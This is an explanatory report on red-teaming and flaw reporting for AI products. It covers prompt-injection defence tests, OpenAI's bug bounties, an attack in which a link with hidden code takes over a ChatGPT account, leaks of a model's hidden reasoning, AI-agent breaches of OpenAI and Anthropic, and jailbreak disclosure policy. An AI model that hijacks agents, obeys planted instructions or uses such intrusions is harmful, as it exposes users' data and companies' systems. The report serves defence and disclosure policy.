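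Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker further. Against the MELON defence on one open model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A developer may gain some protection by keeping a defence secret, but would lose it if the design leaked.

PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers had a similar drawback.

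The researchers left out defences in which the agent commits to a plan before reading outside material. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These designs suit fewer tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Still, the study is evidence that training, prompts and filters are not complete defences, and much weaker evidence against limiting what an agent can do.

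Fixed tests also tend to leave out long conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.1% of the time with a single message and 73.3% over a conversation. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 3.6% and 16.2%. The models ranked differently in the two tests, so the single-message test could not replace the conversation test.

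### What a crowd can and cannot test

A crowd's main advantage is that different people try different things. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared humans with the adaptive search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because many people could attack each scenario and the search had only one run at each. Of the three participants who tried all 29, only one beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

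Human red teamers may not keep their advantage over machines. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that humans succeeded in 13%.

A large number of attacks is useful only if the attacks differ. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained the same small model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 tasks and the other in 11. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four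 set-ups. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned little more from the larger collection. Contest organisers could have the same problem if they pay for each successful attack.

Crowds are also a poor sample of real attackers. Gray Swan claims a community of more than 23,000, but only 464 people took part in the indirect-injection contest, and a few of them had a large influence on the results. A crowd's success rate depends on who takes part and what they try. In the human contest for *The Attacker Moves Second*, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because participants had learned what worked by the time they tried the filtered one, rather than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

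Contest rules exclude much of what a patient attacker would do. In the indirect-injection contest, participants could plant text in only one place, and the agent acted only once. They could not spend months studying a company's systems, plant more text over time, or adjust their plan as the agent responded. The published attack success rates therefore understate what some attackers could achieve, even though participants knew more about each scenario than most real attackers would.

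The scenarios also require little specialist knowledge. Anyone can see, for example, that an agent has shown a patient's record to the wrong person. An open contest is a poor substitute for vetted specialists when the risk is an agent helping with a dangerous biology experiment, because it takes a biologist to judge whether the help was useful.

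## OpenAI's public bounties for flaws in its products

Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model, but attackers may also be able to get other people's private data through mistakes in the ordinary website code behind ChatGPT's accounts, stored conversations and shared links. Since April 2023, OpenAI has paid outsiders to report such mistakes through its public Security Bug Bounty. In March 2026, it added a Safety Bug Bounty for some harms that a conventional security programme would not cover.

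### From report to payment

In October 2026 the security company Parameter found a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account. Goyal explains in *Do the Math* (2026) that the attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation containing hidden code and send someone the link. If that person was signed in, opening the link ran the code with their access. The code could list their conversations, send private ones to an outside server, and act on ChatGPT in their name. The flaw came from combining two features that were harmless separately, so training the model to refuse more requests would not have fixed it.

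When OpenAI (2023) launched the bounty, it chose Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, to manage reports and payments. A report to a bounty first goes through triage, in which staff check whether they can reproduce the flaw, whether it falls within the rules and whether someone else has already reported it, and then rate its severity. Engineers write a fix and repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Payment depends on the flaw's severity.

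Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised its severity from P2 to the more urgent P1 on 21 October, blocked it on 26 October and paid $5,000. On 31 October the developers of an outside component that ChatGPT used to display formulas tightened the component's default settings, which also protects other websites that use it. Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and found no sign that anyone had used it on real users. OpenAI can check that better because it holds the logs.

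A flaw can look more serious as the finder develops the attack further. Parameter's first working version required the victim to connect an app that the researchers controlled. A later version required a single click on a preview button, and the last required the victim only to open the link. Someone who saw only the first version might reasonably have rated the flaw much less serious.

### How the rewards rose

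At launch, OpenAI's bounties ranged from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* announced a new maximum of $100,000 and temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw. The first bonus ran until 30 April and rewarded reports of access-control flaws, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*.

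On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum reward again, to about $172,000, but only through bonuses. The base reward for an exceptional finding stayed at $100,000. Rewards below that level rose more. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, the Codex programming tool or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

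OpenAI multiplies the base by up to three bonuses:

payment = base × report quality × loyalty × new feature

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.15 for a high-quality report and 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature. OpenAI's own example of an exceptional finding comes to $171,925, which implies a multiplier of 1.15 for the highest loyalty tier:

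$100,000 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.30 = $171,925

Clubic points out that this sum is an illustration, not a payment OpenAI has made. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same multipliers to a base of $30,000 gives that figure, so the example seems to assume the highest ordinary base and all three bonuses, and most finders would receive less.

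| One-click account takeover | Reward |
|---|---|
| Old terms, in OpenAI's example | $6,500 |
| New terms, highest ordinary base, no bonus | $30,000 |
| With a high-quality report | $34,500 |
| With a high-quality report on a new feature | $44,850 |
| With both, for someone in the top loyalty tier | $51,577 |

The quality bonus encourages researchers to send a reliable proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the flaw every time. OpenAI says this helps its engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could exploit it and judge the damage. It also shifts some of the checking from OpenAI's staff to the researcher.

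The loyalty programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. A researcher who has already spent time learning how a large system fits together can look for the next flaw with less effort, and the bonus gives that person a reason to stay with OpenAI's programme rather than move to another company's. OpenAI also sets aside extra money for short campaigns on new features, so that people search the new code soon after its release.

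OpenAI also promised to make up the difference on rewards from the 30 days before the announcement, counting both base and loyalty awards. Parameter's reward appears to fall within that period. If OpenAI gave the flaw the highest ordinary base award, Parameter would be due another $25,000. On the day of the announcement, Infobae still reported the payment as $5,000. Two days earlier, the software developer Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, had called $5,000 "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

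### Why most jailbreaks are excluded

The Security Bug Bounty has never paid for reports of dangerous answers from a model. OpenAI said in 2023 that this was because model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

If a website displays a conversation without checking who owns it, an engineer can add the check, repeat the attack and see it fail every time. If a second person reports the same flaw, staff can recognise the duplicate and pay only the first person, so each bounty pays for a distinct flaw that the company can fix.

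A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and no single line of code causes it. Developers can train the model to refuse the reported wording, but close variants may still work, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. Anthropic had that problem when it blocked the bypass of Claude Fable 5. A company that paid for every jailbreak would have to decide which variants counted as new, and could pay for the same weakness many times. OpenAI's private biology bounty limits this by paying only for universal jailbreaks that pass a set challenge.

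The Safety Bug Bounty covers problems between these two extremes. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak private information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports that an agent can carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, that a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, or that someone can evade a ban or get past the controls on automated accounts. Reports that a user can reach data or features without permission belong in the security programme. The two programmes' triage teams can pass reports to each other.

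Jailbreaks remain out of scope, including those that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its list if it leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An agent hijack can have such steps even though prompt injection in general has no complete fix. For example, engineers could make the agent ask the user before it sends a file to a new address, which would block the theft however the attacker worded the instruction.

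Leaks of reasoning can also have a specific fix, although that fix may not block every way of extracting the text. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning its models write before they answer, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. In August 2026 it closed one way of extracting this reasoning. Xint, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, then found another way through a feature that condenses long conversations. OpenAI fixed this flaw on 23 October and paid $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

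The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks they cannot reproduce, but it also excludes some that would be useful to criminals. An attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 of them read the planted text. Test results near the threshold also depend heavily on luck. In ten attempts, an attack that works half the time has about a 38% chance of falling short of five successes, and one that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of reaching five. With 100 attempts, the weaker attack would have only about a 3% chance of meeting the 50% threshold.

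The rewards are also smaller than those for conventional security flaws. Quinn, a technology journalist, put the maximum at $7,500 when the programme opened, while a flaw that allows an account takeover can now earn four times as much before bonuses. An agent that forwards a user's private emails to a stranger can do as much damage as an account takeover, but people who can find either kind of flaw have a financial reason to look for the conventional one.

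### What bounties yield

Researchers have studied bounties for ordinary software for much longer than those for AI. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) analysed public HackerOne programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that a participant's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher rewards can hardly make up for this. Participants do better by moving to a newly launched programme, where easy flaws remain. A company benefits from a large and changing crowd because newcomers bring skills that earlier participants lacked.

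The few figures available for OpenAI's bounty fit this pattern. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) says that 14 flaws were reported within 24 hours of the launch. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* says that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by late March 2025, or about nine a month. If all 14 early reports earned a reward, the first day produced about 7% of the total for almost two years. Some of those finders may have known about their flaws before OpenAI offered to pay for them.

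A decline in reports may therefore mean only that the easy flaws are gone. OpenAI also keeps adding features, so a steady flow of reports would not show that its security work was failing.

Higher rewards seem to have little effect on the number of reports. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), which also uses HackerOne data, estimates that a 10% increase in the reward brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports, and concludes that money is not the main motive for many participants. If the same relationship held for a fourfold increase, which is a large extrapolation, the company would receive 15% to 32% more reports (a factor of 4^0.1 to 4^0.2) and pay more than four times as much in total.

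That calculation counts a trivial flaw the same as an account takeover, and rewards may have more influence on serious findings. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examined Google's programme after the company raised its rewards in July 2024. High-value reports increased, partly because experienced participants shifted to the better-paid flaws and partly because the rewards attracted skilled newcomers. OpenAI could see a similar effect, since it raised rewards for critical flaws but not for those at the lowest severity level. Its loyalty bonus helps keep veterans, but newcomers earn less than veterans for the same report.

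*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), a study of the bounties for the Chromium and Firefox browsers, also gives some support for paying extra for new code. It recommends encouraging outsiders to search development versions more, so that developers can fix flaws before most users receive them. It also found that outside researchers, the companies' own teams and real attackers tended to find different types of flaw. Outsiders therefore add to what employees find, but a bounty with few reports may be weak evidence about the flaws that attackers look for.

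### Unreliable reports

AI makes it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program included in many other products, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Clubic attributes the decision to a surge of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had described the burden in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025). About 5% of the reports that year had been genuine vulnerabilities, and three or four people usually spent half an hour or more each on every report. At the low end, that is 30 person-hours of triage for each genuine flaw. In a small project, the few people who can do this work also have to fix the flaws.

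The reward itself contributes to the problem. Someone who can generate a report for a few cents profits on average even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500, and loses nothing by wasting the reviewers' time. Larger rewards make such guesses more attractive. Requiring reproducible proof helps, because staff can run the demonstration and reject the report if nothing happens. Clubic notes that OpenAI does not present its quality bonus as a response to AI-written reports, but the bonus should help with them. It does not deter the weakest reports, because people can still submit one without proof and hope for the base reward.

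### AI that finds real flaws

The same technology also helps skilled researchers. On 18 September 2026 the security firm Hacktron disclosed that it had broken into OpenAI's internal systems with help from Anthropic's models. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that the researchers began with a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find and exploit the flaw, but they could not make the attack work consistently. Claude Opus 5, released later, produced a working version in about three hours.

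*Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the researchers combined the forum flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system and reached internal systems in under 72 hours. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) adds that they took over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and spent less than $3,000 on the AI models. Hacktron argues that the difficulty of turning a bug into a reliable attack used to give companies some protection, which AI models are now removing.

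OpenAI fixed the flaw within about 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. InfoCity says the payment covered only the sign-in weakness, because the forum was outside the bounty's scope. A company has good reasons to limit the scope, since it may have no right to invite attacks on another firm's software. But attackers ignore such limits, and in this case the excluded forum was the way in. Bounty hunters motivated by money will spend too little time on connections to other firms' software.

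Cathedral Systems, a start-up that sells cyber operations to the US government and military, found a similar weakness at Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff spent a few days trying to break in without success. Its AI agents then got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules.

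The times of three hours and 12 hours come only from successful attacks, which companies that sell this kind of work have a reason to publicise, so they do not show how often similar attempts would fail. They still suggest that a flaw that once went unexploited because an attack took too much skilled work may not stay unexploited for long.

### Searching from the inside

OpenAI has responded by using its own models to look for flaws before outsiders find them. It had a quarter of its product engineers set aside time for security work with Codex. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* explains that they used it to analyse reported flaws, recreate them in an isolated environment and develop fixes. OpenAI's Defense Factory continues this kind of work, with engineers using the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test the repairs. Recreating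 a flaw helps weed out false alarms, which a model can produce as easily in a company's internal searches as in bounty reports.

In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in Cathedral and Hacktron. OpenAI's reason for extending the earlier effort is the title of TechRadar's article, *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. Cathedral's researchers work with OpenAI's staff and models to look for weaknesses and check that fixes hold. Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, announced in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the firm will give priority to connections with third-party services. Hacktron's researchers get wider access to OpenAI's models for this work through a programme called Daybreak Red.

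OpenAI had already hired another outside security firm, SpecterOps, which has continuously simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems since 2025. A contract lets OpenAI direct testers to areas that the bounty excludes. Hacktron's new assignment covers the kind of gap it used to break in. The public bounty remains useful because outsiders can look for flaws in places that OpenAI's staff and contractors haven't thought to check.

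Running several searches could also help OpenAI estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two independent searches find a and b flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

a × b / m

Suppose OpenAI's engineers found 60 flaws and bounty hunters found 40 in the same version of a product, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 flaws. The two groups would have found 88 of them, leaving about 112 undiscovered. This estimate requires counting the duplicates, which bounty staff usually treat as a nuisance, because the number of reports alone doesn't show how many flaws remain.

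The estimate is too low if both groups tend to find the same easy flaws. That becomes more likely when employees and contractors search with the same AI models, because neither group will find the flaws those models miss. OpenAI would learn more if some of its testers used different tools, as Hacktron did when it broke in with a competitor's model.

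## Rules and legal protection for people who report flaws

OpenAI publishes lists of the flaws it will pay for. A researcher who finds a flaw outside those lists, or in a product whose maker runs no bounty, may not know where to send the report. The researcher may also have broken the company's terms of service while looking for the flaw, and so could risk a ban or a lawsuit by reporting it.

### What AI companies accept

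*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. The sample comes from product lists by Gartner, a market-research firm, so it includes the main developers of frontier models but also many firms that build applications on those models or sell data-analysis tools. For each company, the researchers looked for a reporting channel on bounty platforms, through web searches, on the company's own site, and in a directory of security.txt files, which tell visitors to a website how to report a flaw.

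About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel. Among companies that develop their own models, only 8% had no channel.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and his co-authors divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by topic. To check the labels, two of them independently labelled the same 100 units. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so other readers would probably sort the passages similarly.

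The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting past authorisation checks | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
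| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, but the pattern matches OpenAI's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its public bounties. Companies accept a flaw more readily when a policy describes it by its result, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, than when the flaw is something a model says. One reason, according to Google's policy, is that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That description fits a chatbot that insults the person who provoked it, but not one that helps its user make a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

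A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code on a user's computer, even though its policy didn't mention AI. Only seven companies explicitly refused all reports about AI.

### Whether the policies lag behind

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and with 359 papers from four security conferences. Only 320 of the incidents involved companies in the sample.

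Some policies came years after the research. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft, the first companies in the sample to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, did so only in 2023. The earliest AI-related policy change the researchers found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor added an exclusion. Of the AI mentions in policies, 70% date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. The three collections cover different periods, so these shares are only a rough guide to the delay. Companies may also have accepted AI reports under general rules before they wrote specific ones.

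The policies and the incidents also concern different problems. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the database depends heavily on press coverage. The press reports a chatbot's offensive answers but may never hear of a data leak that a company fixes privately. Piao and his co-authors recommend that companies at least provide a way to report these problems and track them, though they do not argue that companies should pay for every bad answer.

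### When one flaw affects several developers

Each policy covers one company, but many attacks work on several companies' models, as Gray Swan's contests showed. Someone who finds such an attack has to work out which developers it affects and report it to each.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the user accessed it, although developers need those details to reproduce a flaw. Only Google's form and the CERT Coordination Center's had a field for whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which largely determines how urgent a fix is. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, has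 passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. *FLARE-AI* cites the study by Piao and colleagues for the gaps in companies' own policies, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source reporting system that researchers built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, so answering "yes" to the third question stops the submission and shows guidance on where to report it instead.

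The first two answers determine the type of report and the remaining questions. For example, a flaw that an attacker could use but that has done no harm yet is a vulnerability, while one that has caused harm without an attacker is a real-world incident. The reporter then identifies the affected systems, describes the flaw and its likely effects, and can add evidence. The software shows the developer's usage policies so the reporter can say which rule the model's behaviour may break. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

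FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can choose who should receive it, or only download it, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. If a jailbreak works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the reporter names all three models, and the system adds their developers, relevant coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. It then sends the same report to every recipient the reporter has approved.

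This saves the reporter work, but nobody has measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. In the tests so far, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, which helped the team improve the form. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but developers are not obliged to act on the reports they receive.

Sending a report to more organisations also increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Developers also work at different speeds, and if the first to fix a jailbreak publishes it, attackers can use it on the others' models. The recipients therefore need to agree on a publication date, which the CERT Coordination Center helps coordinate for ordinary software.

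### The legal risk to testers

A tester who reports a flaw may have to worry about prosecutors, the company's lawyers and the company's automatic account checks.

Computer-misuse laws forbid unauthorised access to computers, and they can apply to people who mean no harm. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing done solely to find or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. It is unclear whether someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist text or bomb-making advice has found a "security flaw". CyberScoop quotes a warning that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent a company from suing.

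The company's terms of service are a more immediate problem. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading developers' terms prohibited testing for most of the sensitive flaws. A company can enforce its terms in court, but closing the tester's account is quicker and cheaper. A ban can end a research project, because researchers need an account to use most leading models and can't see the answers other users get. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

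Fear of a ban can also affect what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks over dangerous ones, waited for someone else to go first, or shared findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Companies cannot simply stop banning people who try to get past their safeguards, because a tester's account looks much like an attacker's.

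### Two kinds of safe harbour

The 2024 paper proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. In the same year, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

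The paper suggests two ways to protect researchers' accounts without also protecting attackers. The first is for the company to let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts. This stops the company from favouring researchers it likes, but could exclude talented people with no institution, such as the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original Arena. The second is a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. Anyone can use it, including attackers, so staff would have to judge a person's intentions afterwards from the logs.

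Safe-harbour clauses, which promise legal protection to people who report flaws, are now fairly common among companies whose policies mention AI. In the sample that Piao and his co-authors studied, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had such a clause, compared with 18% of the other policies. In total, about 54 companies had one, or one in five of the whole sample.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI testing, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if someone else does. They can also display a banner on their HackerOne page. Adoption is voluntary, so a tester still has to check each company's terms. In the documentation for its general safe harbour, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask about borderline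 methods before they use them.

These safe harbour clauses may not protect people who test jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so it is unclear whether the programmes' legal protection covers jailbreak testing.

### The European rule

The European Union's voluntary code of practice combines both kinds of protection for some testers. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing the models or publishing the results. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's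 account.

The promise has five conditions. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety, or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

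The rule protects evaluators chosen by the companies, which must publish their selection criteria. It probably doesn't cover an outsider with an ordinary account. The chapter mentions bug bounties separately, as one optional way to monitor a model after release, so participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties may also fall outside the rule and remain bound by their non-disclosure agreements.

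A company could also invoke the exception for longer delays for almost any universal jailbreak in biology, since variants may still work after the first fix. The 30-day limit is therefore likely to help most with findings that embarrass the company but don't give attackers a method.

### How open jailbreak reporting should be

In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, in which its staff and staff from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, considered how well ordinary flaw-reporting methods suit AI safeguards. They broadly welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They expected such programmes to help keep safeguards up to date after release and to give researchers practice, but warned that a programme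 does not by itself make a model safer.

They advise developers to look for weaknesses themselves and deal with them before inviting outsiders, to define clearly what counts as a success, and to make attacks easy to reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique ID. According to Professional Security, a developer without mature procedures for handling reports may mishandle the ones it gets.

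The NCSC and AISI left open how public these programmes should be. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes their view that open programmes bring more varied submissions and that invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The two bodies suggest a hybrid in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access. Parsons, an executive at Intigriti, a bounty company that sells both public and private programmes, adds that few people currently have the necessary skills. Private programmes may therefore attract enough of the right people, but many researchers learn in public ones.

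Barton-Cooper, of the research-training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue for more openness. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method and no guarantee of a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used the email address SpaceXAI provides to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

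They suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a record of known dangers could help someone prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence.

The existing channels differ in who may submit a report and in what that person may say afterwards. A company can decide the two separately.

| Channel | Who can report | Payment | What the reporter may disclose |
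|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about a jailbreak without permission, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Nothing covered by the non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once the timing is agreed with Anthropic; may also tell other affected developers |
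| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Anyone who passes an identity check | Bounty funded by developers | Findings, after a limited embargo |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to pressure from the US government after the suspension of Fable 5. The particular risks of biology could also explain part of it. Defenders can repair software after someone publishes a flaw in it, but they have no comparable fix after someone publishes a way to make a pathogen. That is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a weaker reason to stop a tester from warning another developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the biology agreements allow such a warning.

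Strict secrecy can also lead to less careful disclosure. Researchers who refuse to sign an agreement, or whose applications are rejected, have no official place to report a biology jailbreak, and some jailbreakers post their methods on X. Anthropic has made the related argument that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could encourage people to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

The objections to openness apply mainly to inviting everyone to attack a model. A public contest may give malicious users forbidden questions to work on and a grader to confirm when they have succeeded, as Anthropic's demonstration did, while accepting reports from anyone provides neither. If a company protected anyone who claimed to be a tester, an attacker caught asking about weapons could make that claim. Requiring testers to register their accounts in advance would prevent this.

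The work of checking reports is harder to avoid. A surge of unreliable reports helped end the curl project's bounty, and for a biology jailbreak, a specialist may also have to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Including a reference to the original conversation in the report would help, because staff could look up the model's actual answer before asking a biologist to read it.

The proposed clearinghouse would share this work between developers. It would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, and it would release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Developers have an incentive to play down their own failures, and under this proposal they would no longer be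 the only ones judging them.

The CERT Coordination Center is an encouraging precedent, but fixes for jailbreaks are less complete than software patches, so publishing the full method after the embargo would still be risky. For developers' own programmes, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential and letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The same limit would suit a clearinghouse, which would also have to guard its files carefully because a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would attract thieves.

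## Checking who can reach model weights

Stolen weights run without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the thief can retrain the model to remove it, or try jailbreaks for months without anyone noticing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief needs: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might infer from the weights. Running a model is cheap compared with training one. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

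### Why a public bounty is a weak test

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Twenty are mainly technical, such as exploiting outdated software, using stolen passwords or finding a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. A company can't invite the public to try the other 18, which involve wiretaps and leaked signals, break-ins, compromised suppliers, or employees whom the attacker bribes, blackmails or plants.

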